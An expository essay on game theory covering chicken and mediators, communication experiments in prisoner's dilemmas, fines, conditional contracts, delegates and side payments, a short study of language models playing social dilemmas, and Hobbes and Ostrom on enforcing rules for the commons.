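In the game of chicken, the payoff order is T > R > S > P. The only difference from a prisoner's dilemma is that being exploited is better than joint defection. Defection therefore no longer dominates, since a driver should swerve if they expect the other to drive on, and drive on if they expect the other to swerve.

Without help, the drivers might each choose at random. If each drives on with probability 1/3, neither gains by changing alone, and each has an expected payoff of 4⅔. They crash one time in nine.

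Suppose that half the time a mediator tells both drivers to swerve, a quarter of the time tells only Row to swerve, and a quarter of the time tells only Column to swerve. A driver told to drive on knows that the other has been told to swerve, and so gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver told to swerve knows there is a 2/3 chance that the other was told the same. Swerving then gives 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4⅔ on average, and driving on gives 7 × 2/3, which is also 4⅔, so this driver has no reason to disobey. If both obey, they never crash, and each gets 5¼ on average.

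The mediator can't get each driver the 6 points they would have if both always swerved. If the mediator more often told both to swerve, a driver told to swerve would be more confident that the other would too, and would drive on. Drivers told to swerve obey because the other may have been told to drive on. The instructions must also be private, because a driver who knew that both had been told to swerve would drive on.

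With a public signal, such as a traffic light that gives each driver right of way half the time, drivers in this game average 4½ each, slightly less than the 4⅔ they get from choosing at random. A public signal does better than random choice in another game of chicken, described by Narahari, with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0. In that game, players average 2.5 each by choosing at random, 3 with a public coin toss and 3⅓ with a private mediator.

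Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012) show in *On the Value of Correlation* that in games with two players, two moves each and no negative payoffs, a mediator who can only recommend moves can raise the players' total payoff by at most a third over their best Nash equilibrium. If one player has a third move, or a third player joins, the possible gain has no limit. They also use a prisoner's dilemma to prove that, even in the smallest games, there is no limit to the gap between the best total a mediator can get by recommending moves and the best total someone could get by enforcing them. For example, if T is 1,001, R is 1,000, P is 1 and S is 0, enforcement gives the players a total of 2,000 and recommendation gives them 2.

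A signal can also help in the stag hunt. A hunter who is told to hunt the stag, and is sure the other has been told the same, will do so. In both games the players need to match their choices to each other's, and a signal lets them do so. In the prisoner's dilemma each player already knows that defecting is the best reply to anything the other might do, and a signal doesn't remove the temptation to defect.

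An unenforced promise is also a signal. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) models two players who each either declare an intention to cooperate or say nothing, see what the other did, and then choose their moves. Game theorists call such declarations cheap talk because they don't affect the payoffs and bind nobody. The players therefore still face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and in a single meeting the dominance argument still applies.

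### What happens when people talk

Experiments have nevertheless repeatedly found that people who talk before they choose cooperate much more. In Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977), *Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior*, groups of eight played once for real money. If all eight cooperated, each earned $2.50, and if all eight defected, nobody earned anything. Whatever the others did, defecting earned a player $8 more than cooperating but cost the other seven $1.50 each, or $10.50 altogether, so the group earned the most when everyone cooperated.

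The groups differed only in what happened before the choice. In some, members had no contact with each other. Some talked for ten minutes about an unrelated topic, the proportion of people at various income levels in Eugene, Oregon. Others discussed the game but could not ask each other for commitments. The rest discussed the game and then took turns saying publicly what they would do.

*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports a similar experiment in which pairs of students in Amsterdam also played once, with payoffs of 12, 8, 4 and 0. All the students met their partners, so they had the same reason to worry about facing the other person in every condition. In the baseline condition they met only after choosing. In the others they met first, either for ten seconds in silence or for two minutes of talk. Some of those who talked could say anything,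 while others could not say anything that either choice would make a lie, which ruled out promises.

| Study | Before choosing | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Dawes and colleagues, groups of eight | No contact | 30% |
| | Talk about something else | 32% |
| | Discussion of the game | 72% |
| | Discussion, then a public commitment from everyone | 71% |
| He and colleagues, pairs | No meeting | 21% |
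| | Silent meeting | slightly above 21% |
| | Talk without promises | 43% |
| | Talk without restrictions | 77% |

Reviews of the wider literature also find that communication raises cooperation. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), covered 35 years of experiments. A later meta-analysis, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010), pooled 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01), a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. The effect was much larger for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46), and it was larger in bigger groups. He et al., citing both meta-analyses, put the average effect of meeting and talking at 40 percentage points.

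A written promise from a stranger may not increase cooperation. *Narcissistic and dependent traits and behavior in four archetypal 2-person, 2-choice games* (2024) tested the effect of messages in a "closed bag exchange." In the usual version of this game, two people swap closed bags and each can cheat by handing over an empty one, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Without a message, 75 of 96 participants cooperated, and 72 of 93 did so after a message that promised cooperation. So many cooperated without a message that a promise had little room to raise the rate. A threat reduced cooperation to 34 of 93 participants.

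### Why talk works

The evidence is against the idea that talk works simply because people who have met find it harder to hurt each other. Ten minutes of unrelated conversation made almost no difference in the groups of eight, and neither did a silent meeting in Amsterdam. *How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations* reports the same of a prisoner's dilemma with three choices, where talk about the task raised cooperation and other talk did not. But brief acquaintance is not the same as belonging to a group. Pavitt (2018), in *The Path to Cooperative Action during Group Social Dilemmas*, treats group identity, trust and norms of reciprocity as among the things that work together with communication. Discussing a shared problem may lead people to think of themselves as a group in a way that discussing income statistics doesn't.

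Another explanation is that people keep their promises. The round of commitments in Dawes and colleagues' experiment added nothing, but it was a poor test because the experimenters required every member to make a statement. All of them promised to cooperate, which, as Dawes points out, was the only sensible thing to say whatever they intended. Nobody could learn anything from the promises, and 29 per cent of those who made them defected. The students in Amsterdam could choose whether to promise. Most did, most of those kept their word, and cooperation was 34 points higher than among pairs who could talk but not promise.

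Free talk lets people both keep their own promises and believe their partners'. He and colleagues tried to separate these effects by asking students, before and after they met, how likely their partners were to cooperate. They estimate that about 74 per cent of the 56-point gap between no meeting and free talk came from "type recognition", or learning whether a partner was cooperative. They attribute the other 26 per cent to commitment, the reluctance to break one's own word. By these figures, a little over half of the extra cooperation that promises produced came from what listeners learned from them. The exact division is uncertain because it relies on the students' stated beliefs, for which the experimenters did not pay them. But students predicted their partners' choices better than chance, and pairs who met but could not make promises still cooperated twice as often as pairs who had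 not met.

In the groups of eight, by contrast, people were very poor at predicting which of the others would cooperate. They may have relied on an overall impression of the group. Dawes reports that all three studies that asked about expectations found a strong link between expecting others to cooperate and cooperating oneself. This is odd if the participants cared only about money, because in the groups of eight a defector gained $8 whatever the others did. The link makes sense if many people are willing to cooperate but don't want to be the only ones. It could also arise because people who have decided to cooperate assume that others are like them.

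Kitakaji, Hizen and Ohnuma (2025) let only some members of a group talk and found signs that the effect depends on people's motives. People with a general concern for others' results cooperated more after the conversation whether or not they had taken part. People concerned mainly with their own results cooperated if they had taken part themselves. The first type might need only reassurance about the others, while the second may have to be involved personally. A study by He and colleagues, which measured social preferences in a separate test, found something consistent with this. Students whom the test classed as selfish cooperated much less than the rest when there was no meeting beforehand, but the difference shrank or vanished when they met first.

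Dawes himself proposed that talk makes people think. On this view, the financial incentive is obvious to everyone, but people need time and prompting to notice that they also care about fairness, other people and their own conscience. His strongest evidence comes from experiments in which the participants didn't talk. The experimenter read them a 938-word sermon about group benefit, exploitation, whales and ethics, and they cooperated about as often as the groups that had discussed the game, though they had made no promises and learned nothing about one another. Dawes admits that the sermon mixed logic with emotional appeal and social pressure, and that participants may simply have done what the experimenter seemed to want.

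This seems to conflict with Shafir and Tversky's finding that people cooperate less when they can see clearly that defecting gives them more in each case. Both can be true if cooperation depends on what people are thinking about. Telling a person what the other player has done draws attention to the comparison between payoffs of 5 and 3, while a discussion or a sermon draws attention to what happens to everybody.

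Discussion may also raise cooperation because people who talk face to face can threaten each other. Bonacich ran five-person games with discussion in the 1970s and found cooperation rates of 93 and 94 per cent, but had no silent groups for comparison. According to Dawes, Bonacich's tapes include joking threats to push a defector down the stairs or expose them in the student newspaper. In experiments by Dawes and colleagues, group members warned that a defector would have to live with it for life, and some asked to leave by the back door to avoid those who had betrayed them. If people expect this kind of treatment, discussion adds a penalty for defection as well as acting as a signal. The Amsterdam design reduces this worry, since the baseline pairs also expected to meet, the experimenters revealed the results only at the end, and the students left one at a time. It can't remove the worry,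 because a defector who has just made a promise has more reason to be ashamed than one who has said nothing.

The evidence doesn't necessarily refute the claim that a signal can't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because the experimenters controlled the money but not what else the participants cared about. Suppose that in the standard game, a player who breaks a promise to someone who has kept theirs feels discomfort equivalent to losing 3 points. The payoff for defecting alone falls from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 for joint cooperation, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Cooperating is then the better choice for anyone who thinks the other player is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate, and an exchange of promises can provide that assurance. On this account, the promises are only a signal, and they work because the players' consciences have already changed the payoffs. If the discomfort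 is equivalent to less than 2 points, defection still dominates and the promises don't help, as theory predicts.

The same account explains why recognising a cooperative partner helps. A player with the standard payoffs would exploit such a partner, so recognising one leads to cooperation only if the player would rather match a cooperator than exploit one. The size of the communication effect therefore suggests that many people in these experiments were not playing a prisoner's dilemma, or stopped playing one when they began to talk. The experiments don't settle how much each explanation contributes. Hoenow and Pourviseh ran a public-goods experiment with 216 villagers and still describe the exact mechanisms as largely unclear (*Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, 2024).

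People often keep promises in repeated games too, including with machines. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studied repeated prisoner's dilemmas with chat, some between people and some between a person and an AI. Players kept 94 to 98 per cent of their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. Keeping a promise may be in a player's own interest when the same partner plays the next round, so these figures are weaker evidence of conscience than those from one-off games.

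The experiments also show that without enforcement, people who talk first still depend on getting a cooperative partner. Nearly a quarter of the Amsterdam students defected after talking freely, and their partners could do nothing about it. Dawes calls the experiments he reviewed "lousy simulations" of overpopulation and pollution, where millions of people who will never meet have to make the choice. Someone dealing with a stranger for high stakes will want more assurance than the stranger's apparent honesty, and may prefer to arrange beforehand for defection to be impossible or penalized.

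## Contracts, penalties and delegates that bind the players

A binding device changes the game, but the players won't necessarily cooperate in the new one. A fine can be too small, the players may not sign a contract, and players who can promise each other money may use those promises to exploit each other. Every binding device also needs someone who can see what the players did and act on it, and the calculations below assume that this condition is met.

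### Fines

Suppose anyone who defects must pay a fine of f. A player who cooperates still gets 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, but a player who defects now gets 5 − f against a cooperator and 1 − f against a defector.

1. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 is greater than 5 − f, so the fine has to be above 2.
2. If the other player defects, cooperating is better when 0 is greater than 1 − f, so the fine has to be above 1.

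A fine above 2 meets both conditions. Cooperation is then the dominant strategy, so joint cooperation is the only equilibrium and nobody pays the fine. Smaller fines give other results.

| Fine | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | Chicken |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | Cooperation dominates |

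If the fine is below 1, both players still defect, and they end up worse off unless whoever collects the money gives it back. With a fine of 0.5, each gets 0.5 instead of 1.

A fine between 1 and 2 turns the game into chicken. With a fine of 1.5, a player who expects the other to cooperate should defect, since 3.5 is more than 3, and a player who expects the other to defect should cooperate, since 0 is more than −0.5. The game has two equilibria without randomising, and in each, one player gets 3.5 and the other 0. The player who gets 0 would have been better off with no fine. If both players randomise, each defects half the time and averages 1.5. A recommendation is now useful, as it was for the two drivers. A public coin toss that decides who defects gives each player 1.75 on average, and neither gains by ignoring it.

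If the collector sometimes fails to catch defectors, the players' incentives depend on the average fine. A fine of 6 collected one time in four averages 1.5, so it produces a game of chicken rather than cooperation.

A fine above 2 also fails to protect a player who cooperates while the other defects by mistake or out of spite. That player still gets 0. Courts that award damages for a broken contract often make the offender pay the victim enough to leave them as well off as if the contract had been kept. Here a lone cooperator should have had 3, so the defector pays 3 and keeps 2. A player who cooperates now gets 3 whatever the other does, while a player who defects gets 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects.

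### Contracts that need two signatures

A contract to cooperate doesn't help if each signature binds the signer whether or not the other player signs. Signing would then be the same as cooperating, so defection would still dominate. A clause that puts the contract into effect only if both players sign solves this. If both sign, both have to cooperate and each gets 3. If either refuses, neither is bound, both defect and each gets 1. A player therefore never loses by signing, and gains 2 if the other signs as well.

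Both players signing is an equilibrium. So is neither signing, because one signature alone changes nothing, but this second equilibrium is fragile. If Row thinks Column will sign with probability q, signing raises Row's expected payoff by 2q, which is positive for any q above zero. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a hunter had to be more than 75 per cent sure that the other would hunt stag. Joint refusal therefore fails Selten's trembling-hand test, since even the slightest chance that the other player signs by accident is a reason to sign. By Tilley's criterion, the game with the contract is no longer a tragedy.

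This depends on signing being free. If signing costs 0.1 in time or lawyers' fees, Row gains by it only if 2q is more than 0.1, which means Row must think Column is more than 5 per cent likely to sign. Two players who are each convinced that the other won't sign will then both refuse, and a small chance that the other signs by mistake is no longer enough to change their minds.

The players also have to settle on the same contract. Narahari offers them two, one to cooperate (worth 2 each) and the coin-toss contract (worth 3 each on average). If they sign different contracts, neither takes effect and both get 1. Both signing the same contract is an equilibrium, whichever contract it is. In another equilibrium, each signs the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, and averages only 5/3, less than either contract would give them.

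Narahari proves that players can sign, in equilibrium, a contract for any plan that gives each of them at least what they could guarantee alone. In the standard game each player can guarantee only 1, so the range of possible contracts is wide. For example, a contract could have both players cooperate a third of the time and Column cooperate alone the rest of the time. Row would then average 4⅓ and Column 1. If this is the only contract available, Column loses nothing by signing it, so the terms may depend on who drafts the contract.

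Narahari also says that players may be unable to use contracts because the enforcer can't observe what they do, the sanctions are too weak, or a move involves a right that a player can't sign away.

### Delegates

A mediator can help in the prisoner's dilemma if it makes moves for the players, but not if it only recommends them. Suppose each player can cooperate, defect or delegate the choice to a mediator that has announced its plan beforehand. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. Monderer and Tennenholtz studied mediators of this kind, which can act for players who delegate but can't force anyone to do so.

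| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 5 by delegating, because the mediator defects for Row. If Column defects, Row gets 1 either way. If Column delegates, Row gets 1 by defecting and 3 by delegating. So delegating always does at least as well as defecting, and does better when Column also delegates.

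Joint delegation is an equilibrium, since a player who leaves it drops from 3 to 1 or 0. Joint defection is still an equilibrium too, because a player who delegates alone still gets 1. As with the contract, any chance that the other will delegate is a reason to do so. (Narahari's first contract, written as a third move, produces a table of exactly this form.)

The mediator has to be reliable, though. Suppose that when only one player has delegated, the mediator mistakenly cooperates with probability ε. A player who delegates against a defector now averages 1 − ε, and a player who defects against a delegator averages 1 + 4ε. If Row thinks Column will delegate with probability q and otherwise defect, delegating is better only if q is greater than ε/(2 − 3ε). That threshold is about half of 1 per cent for an error rate of 1 per cent, and about 6 per cent for an error rate of 10 per cent. These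 thresholds are low, but because they are above zero, joint defection passes the trembling-hand test again.

The delegation also has to be irrevocable. A player who could secretly take the decision back after the other had delegated would defect and get 5 instead of 3. Both players would do this, so both would defect, as they would without delegation.

The mediator's plan works because it treats a lone delegator differently from a pair. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, compare two kinds of intermediary. The weak kind cannot react when a player opts out, so that player can expect everyone else to carry on with the original plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only plan that both players will accept from such an intermediary is joint defection. Whenever a plan has Row cooperate, Row would get 1 or 2 points more by defecting,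 so Row does better by opting out and always defecting.

The strong kind of mediator can direct the remaining players against anyone who opts out. It can sustain any plan that gives each player at least what that player could guarantee against hostile opponents, which is 1 in the standard game. These plans include joint cooperation, a coin toss that gives each player 2.5, and the lopsided plan that gives Row 4⅓ and Column 1. In other games, players might doubt that the mediator would carry out its threat, because a punishment can hurt those who inflict it. In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing Row doesn't hurt Column. If Row opts out and defects, the mediator gets Column 1 by defecting and would get Column 0 by cooperating.

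Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg are mostly worried about intermediaries who are too successful. Sellers in a cartel cooperate with each other at their customers' expense, so a regulator would like them to defect. The regulator can't rely on defection being dominant, since a strong enough intermediary can still hold the cartel together. Two conditions together rule out every alternative: each player can guarantee the intended payoff by making the intended move, and any departure from the intended outcome lowers the players' total payoff. Under any other arrangement, at least one player would get less than they could secure alone, and would refuse.

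The damages rule meets both conditions when the intended outcome is joint cooperation. Each player can guarantee a payoff of 3 by cooperating, and the total payoff is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. No intermediary could therefore persuade both players to do anything else. The fine of 2.5 does not meet the conditions, because a cooperator who faces a defector gets 0. Although cooperation is dominant under the fine, a strong intermediary could still sustain a plan in which one player exploits the other.

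### Conditional commitments

Instead of hiring a mediator, the players might each make a binding commitment that depends on the other, the obvious one being "I will cooperate if you do". If both make this commitment, the outcome is still unsettled, because they can keep their word either by both cooperating or by both defecting. Some other pairs of commitments can't be kept at all. If Row promises to match Column's move and Column promises to do the opposite of Row's, no pair of moves fulfils both promises.

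The circle disappears if each commitment depends on what the other player has committed to, and not on what the other player does. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* discusses contracts in which each player is committed to honour the contract on condition that the other is committed to honour it too. "I will cooperate if you have signed a copy of this document, and otherwise I will defect" is an example. Anyone can check whether the other signature is there without first working out how the other player will move. The payoffs are the same as those from delegating. (In a later variant the players submit computer programs that read each other.)

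When the players move in turn, one conditional commitment is enough for cooperation. Hume's first farmer would help a neighbour who was certain to imitate him, so only the second farmer needs to commit to imitating the other. Both then get 3 points, which is 2 more than the second farmer would get without the commitment.

But a selfish second farmer would rather commit to returning the help only with some probability x, if he could. The first farmer then expects 3x from helping and 1 from not helping, so he helps as long as x is more than a third. The second farmer expects 3x + 5(1 − x) = 5 − 2x, which is larger the smaller x is. He will therefore choose an x just above a third and expect nearly 4⅓, leaving the first farmer barely better off than if neither helped. The result is Pareto optimal, but it isn't joint cooperation, and most of the gain goes to the player who could make the commitment.

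### Paying the other player to cooperate

Players might also bind themselves to pay for cooperation. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who have clear rights and can bargain without cost will pay each other to reach an efficient result. If a rancher's cattle do more damage to a farmer's crops than the cattle are worth to the rancher, the farmer can pay the rancher to keep fewer. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player harms the other by defecting, so each has a reason to pay the other to cooperate. Varian (1994), in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*, turned this idea into a two-stage procedure. Each player first names a sum they will pay if the other cooperates, and then they play the game knowing both offers.

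In the standard game each player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator, so an offer to pay the other player 2 for cooperating is just enough to cancel that gain. If both players make this offer, the payments cancel out when both cooperate, and a lone defector pays 2 to the cooperator.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

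Cooperating is now as good as defecting if the other player cooperates, and better if the other player defects. Neither player wants to offer less, since the other would then defect, and neither wants to offer more than necessary. If these are the only payments allowed, joint cooperation is an equilibrium of the whole procedure.

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, asked what happens if the players can attach binding payments to any combination of moves, including their own. They found that the arrangement above can unravel. Suppose Column has offered 2, and Row, instead of doing likewise, promises Column 1.1 for each act of cooperation by either player. Row is in effect promising to pay a penalty for cooperating. The payoffs become:

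| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2.8, 3.2 | 0.9, 4.1 |
| **Row defects** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Row has made defection its own dominant strategy again. Column sees this and cooperates, because cooperating gives Column 1.1 and defecting gives 1. Row gets 3.9, instead of the 3 it would have got by matching Column's offer. Column could do the same to Row, so a pair of fair offers is not an equilibrium.

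To find out when this happens, Jackson and Wilkie work out each player's "solo payoff", the most that player could get if no one else could offer payments. In the standard game it is 4. Row defects, collects 5, and pays Column just over 1 to make up for what Column loses by cooperating. A player can get the solo payoff even when the other has made offers, by promising to return any unwanted payment. So an outcome can last only if it gives each player at least their solo payoff. That would take a total of 8, but the two players can get at most 6 between them.

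In Jackson and Wilkie's own example of failure, the payoffs are 4, 2, 0 and −1, and the solo payoff is 3. Every equilibrium is inefficient, and the players choose their offers at random. But payments can support joint cooperation in some other prisoner's dilemmas. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, as in Bill and Rose's exchange of caps, the solo payoff is 4 − 1 = 3, which is no more than a player gets from joint cooperation. In a symmetric game, the selfish offer beats joint cooperation whenever T + S is greater than R + P. The two sums are equal in any simple swap, so there the selfish offer only matches joint cooperation.

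The trouble comes from two people making offers at once. When only one side does harm, as when a steel mill dirties a laundry's washing, Jackson and Wilkie find that payments lead to the efficient result, as Coase expected. When both sides can pay, payments can even eliminate an efficient equilibrium. In one of their examples, that equilibrium is worth 2 to each player, but it doesn't survive because each can use payments to steer the other to an outcome worth 3 to the payer and 0 to the other.

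The simplest way to stop two players from cancelling each other's promises is to add a third person. With only two players, Row might try to rule out defecting by promising Column a huge sum if Row defects, but Column can cancel this by promising the same sum back. If Row promises the sum to both Column and a third person, Column would have to promise Row twice what Column would receive to cancel it. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with at least three participants, payments can support any outcome that everyone likes at least as well as some equilibrium of the original game. The third person needs no moves or interests of their own, and can hold deposits and return them to those who cooperate. This works as long as the third person doesn't conspire with one of the players.

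The players could also sign a contract that forbids any further contracts, or agree on the moves themselves. Jackson and Wilkie contrast their result with one by Kalai and Samet, whose players vote on a joint plan and reach a Pareto optimal agreement given enough rounds. A unanimous vote binds those players to the plan, whereas a player who has only promised money is still free to choose a move. Jackson and Wilkie argue that the order of offers makes little difference to their conclusion, but *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that taking turns is more efficient, in one sense of the term, than making offers simultaneously.

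### Payments in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested the simpler procedure, in which players can pay only for the other's cooperation. Andreoni and Varian ran the first test in 1999, using payoffs of 9, 6, 3 and 0 for one player and 11, 7, 4 and 0 for the other. Charness, Fréchette and Qin tested three more games in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2005). Each of their nine sessions had 16 students, chosen for high grades or a background in mathematics or science, who played 25 rounds with randomly changing partners. Students could offer payments in only six of the sessions.

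| | Cooperated without payments | Cooperated with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Varian | 26% | 50% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 1 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 2 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Charness and colleagues, game 3 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

The effect is large, but many students still defected. One reason is that the offers predicted by theory don't make cooperation dominant in the three later games. In the first of these, one player's payoffs are 52, 40, 28 and 8 and the other's are 60, 52, 24 and 8. If the first player offers 12 and the second offers 16, joint cooperation gives them 44 and 48. Joint defection still gives 28 and 24, and neither player gains by switching to cooperation alone. The payments turn the dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where each player has to trust the other to cooperate. Andreoni and Varian's game was easier because offers one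 unit above the minimum made cooperation strictly dominant for both players.

About 68 per cent of the pairs of offers in Charness and colleagues' experiment were large enough to make joint cooperation an equilibrium. People's responses depended on details that the theory ignores. An offer that exactly cancelled the temptation to defect produced less cooperation than a slightly more generous one, and cooperation rose by a further 18 to 38 percentage points when both offers were above the minimum. Charness and colleagues compare a bare minimum offer to a stingy proposal that people reject because rejecting it costs them nothing. Equal offers also worked best, even though the two players had different payoffs. In the first game, both students cooperated 77 per cent of the time when they made equal offers within the range the theory predicts, compared with 40 per cent when the offers widened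 the gap between their final payoffs.

These experiments don't test Jackson and Wilkie's result, because the students couldn't promise to pay for their own cooperation, as the selfish offer requires. The offer wouldn't have been profitable anyway. In the first game of Charness and colleagues, the first player could have collected 52 by defecting and paid the other 16 to accept it, but the remaining 36 is less than the 40 from joint cooperation. The selfish offer also brings less than joint cooperation in their other two games. In Andreoni and Varian's game it would bring the players 5 and 8, exactly what they get from joint cooperation after the minimum payments of 4 and 3. So the results show that people use side payments fairly well in games that suit side payments. The standard payoffs remain the harder case, because each player would gain a point by making the selfish offer.

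### Language models as players

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four mechanisms, one at a time, by having six large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, play four social dilemmas against one another, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Without the mechanisms, the models defected throughout, unlike many human subjects in one-shot experiments. The mechanisms were repeated play with the same partner, reputation, a mediator to whom players could delegate, and contracts for payments that depended on the moves. Each can support cooperation in equilibrium while leaving the players free to act as before. Contracts and mediation worked best, while the cooperation that came from repetition fell sharply when partners varied. In a simulated population where higher-scoring models became more common, cooperation under the mechanisms increased.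 The models mostly explained their choices by self-interest, so the mechanisms seem to have changed their incentives rather than made them kinder.

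## Who makes and enforces the rules

Fines, contracts and delegates all depend on somebody who can see what the players did and penalize them for it. Hobbes thought this had to be a ruler with power over everyone. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argued that without a government, each person has reason to strike first and nobody can rely on a promise. Like Hume's farmer who helps today, whoever keeps their side of a bargain first has no assurance that the other will follow. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," Hobbes wrote. His remedy was for everyone to agree with one another to hand their power to a sovereign, who would punish anyone who broke an agreement. People would then have reason to keep their own promises and to believe other people's.

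The argument concerns a whole society, so it needs a dilemma with more than two players.

### A dilemma with many players

Economists often study this with a public goods game. A public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it, such as a sea wall. Suppose four players each have 20 tokens and can put any number into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four players, including any who gave nothing. Each token in the pot therefore returns 0.4 tokens to every player.

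| The other three players | Player keeps all 20 | Player gives all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives | 20 | 8 |
| One gives 20 | 28 | 16 |
| Two give 20 each | 36 | 24 |
| All three give 20 each | 44 | 32 |

In every row, the player ends up with 12 more tokens by keeping the money, because each token given returns only 0.4 to the player. Keeping everything is the dominant move, but if all four players do it, each ends up with 20 tokens instead of the 32 each would have had if all four had given everything. The game has this form whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players.

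With more than two players, a group can gain from cooperating even if some members free ride. If three of four players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the three get 24 each, which is more than the 20 they would get if nobody gave. But each of the three would rather be the free rider. It's also harder to tell who cheated. In a two-player game, players can work out from their own result what the other did. In the four-player game, a player who gave 20 and got 24 can work out that the others gave 40 between them, but not whether two of them gave everything or all three held something back.

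The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that rational, self-interested people won't act in their common interest unless the group is small or somebody coerces them. He left open what middle-sized groups would do, because that depends on how noticeable each person's contribution is.

Hardin's shared pasture is the same game, except that the players share a harm instead of a benefit. Suppose an extra cow is worth 1 unit to its owner and does 2 units of damage to the grass, spread evenly over ten herders. The owner gains 0.8 and each of the other nine loses 0.2. Every herder therefore adds cows, and together they ruin the pasture.

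### The state or private property

In 1968, Hardin proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected, with taxes and private property as examples. Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the commons*, collected more sweeping claims by other writers and by Hardin himself later. William Ophuls wrote in 1973 that even if we avoid the tragedy of the commons, it will be only through "the tragic necessity of Leviathan". In 1978 Hardin wrote that people in a crowded world must answer to a coercive force outside their own minds, which he also called "Leviathan", after Hobbes. Robert Smith, by contrast, wrote in 1981 that the only way to save shared natural resources was to privatize them.

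Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on shared resources, points out that these claims contradict each other, since two different things can't both be the only solution. Both camps also assume that a solution has to come from outside. Prisoners can't change the prosecutor's offer because they are in jail, but people who share a pasture or a fishing ground can often change their own rules.

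Private property doesn't remove the need for enforcement either. If two herders divide a meadow in half, each has a reason to look after their own grass, but they have to build and watch a fence. Where rain falls unpredictably, one half may be lush while the other is bare, so dividing the meadow may impoverish both herders. Water and fish are harder to divide. A government can give a fisher the right to catch a certain amount, but the fish stock usually remains commonly owned.

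The case for the state assumes that the state knows what people are doing. Ostrom shows why this matters with a game between two herders. Each gets 10 if both show restraint and 0 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder gets 11 and the other gets −1. A herder therefore gains exactly 1 by overgrazing, whatever the other does. If an authority always fines overgrazers 2, both herders show restraint and each gets 10.

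Now suppose the authority makes mistakes. It fines an overgrazer with probability y, and a restrained herder with probability x.

1. On average, overgrazing costs 2y in fines and restraint costs 2x.
2. Restraint is the better choice only if the difference, 2y − 2x, is more than the 1 that overgrazing gains.
3. So y has to exceed x by more than a half.

If the authority judges each herder correctly 70 per cent of the time, both herders overgraze and each ends up with −1.4, which is worse than the 0 they would have had without any authority. The authority has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time to prevent this.

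A heavier fine can make up for poor information. With a fine of 3 and the same 70 per cent accuracy, herders who break the rule pay 1.2 more on average than those who follow it, so restraint is the better choice whatever others do. But herders who have done nothing wrong still pay an average of 0.9 each, which leaves them with 9.1 instead of 10.

Real governments have made matters worse in this way. According to Ostrom, several countries nationalised forests that villages had long owned and regulated, arguing that villagers couldn't manage them. The governments employed too few foresters to enforce the new rules, and paid them so little that many took bribes. In practice, forests once open only to villagers became open to anyone. She cites studies from Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India.

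### Who pays for the enforcer?

People also have to set up the authority that enforces the rules. Once it exists, everyone benefits from it, including those who did nothing to create it, so an enforcer is itself a public good. People who can't get themselves to contribute to other public goods would seem unable to contribute to this one. The objection applies fully to Hobbes, because he asks people who can't trust one another's agreements to found a state by agreement.

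*Governing the commons* (Ostrom, 1990) takes this objection from the political scientist Robert Bates and the social theorist Jon Elster. Bates argued that new rules are subject to the same incentive problems they are meant to solve. Elster made the same point about punishment. A selfish worker has little reason to ostracise a colleague who refuses to join the union, because the punisher bears the burden while all the workers share the benefit. The others could punish anyone who doesn't take part, but that punishment raises the same problem, and so on without end.

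The regress can sometimes be avoided, because the second dilemma need not be as hard as the first. Suppose a guard who can make all four players give their 20 tokens charges each player 4 tokens, starts work only if all four have paid, and otherwise returns the money. A player who pays gets 28 if the others pay too, and 20 if they don't. A player who refuses gets 20 either way. Paying therefore never leaves a player worse off and may leave them better off, as with a contract that takes effect only when both players have signed. This works for four people, but among a million somebody will always refuse, and if the guard will start with fewer payments, everyone has a reason to let others pay.

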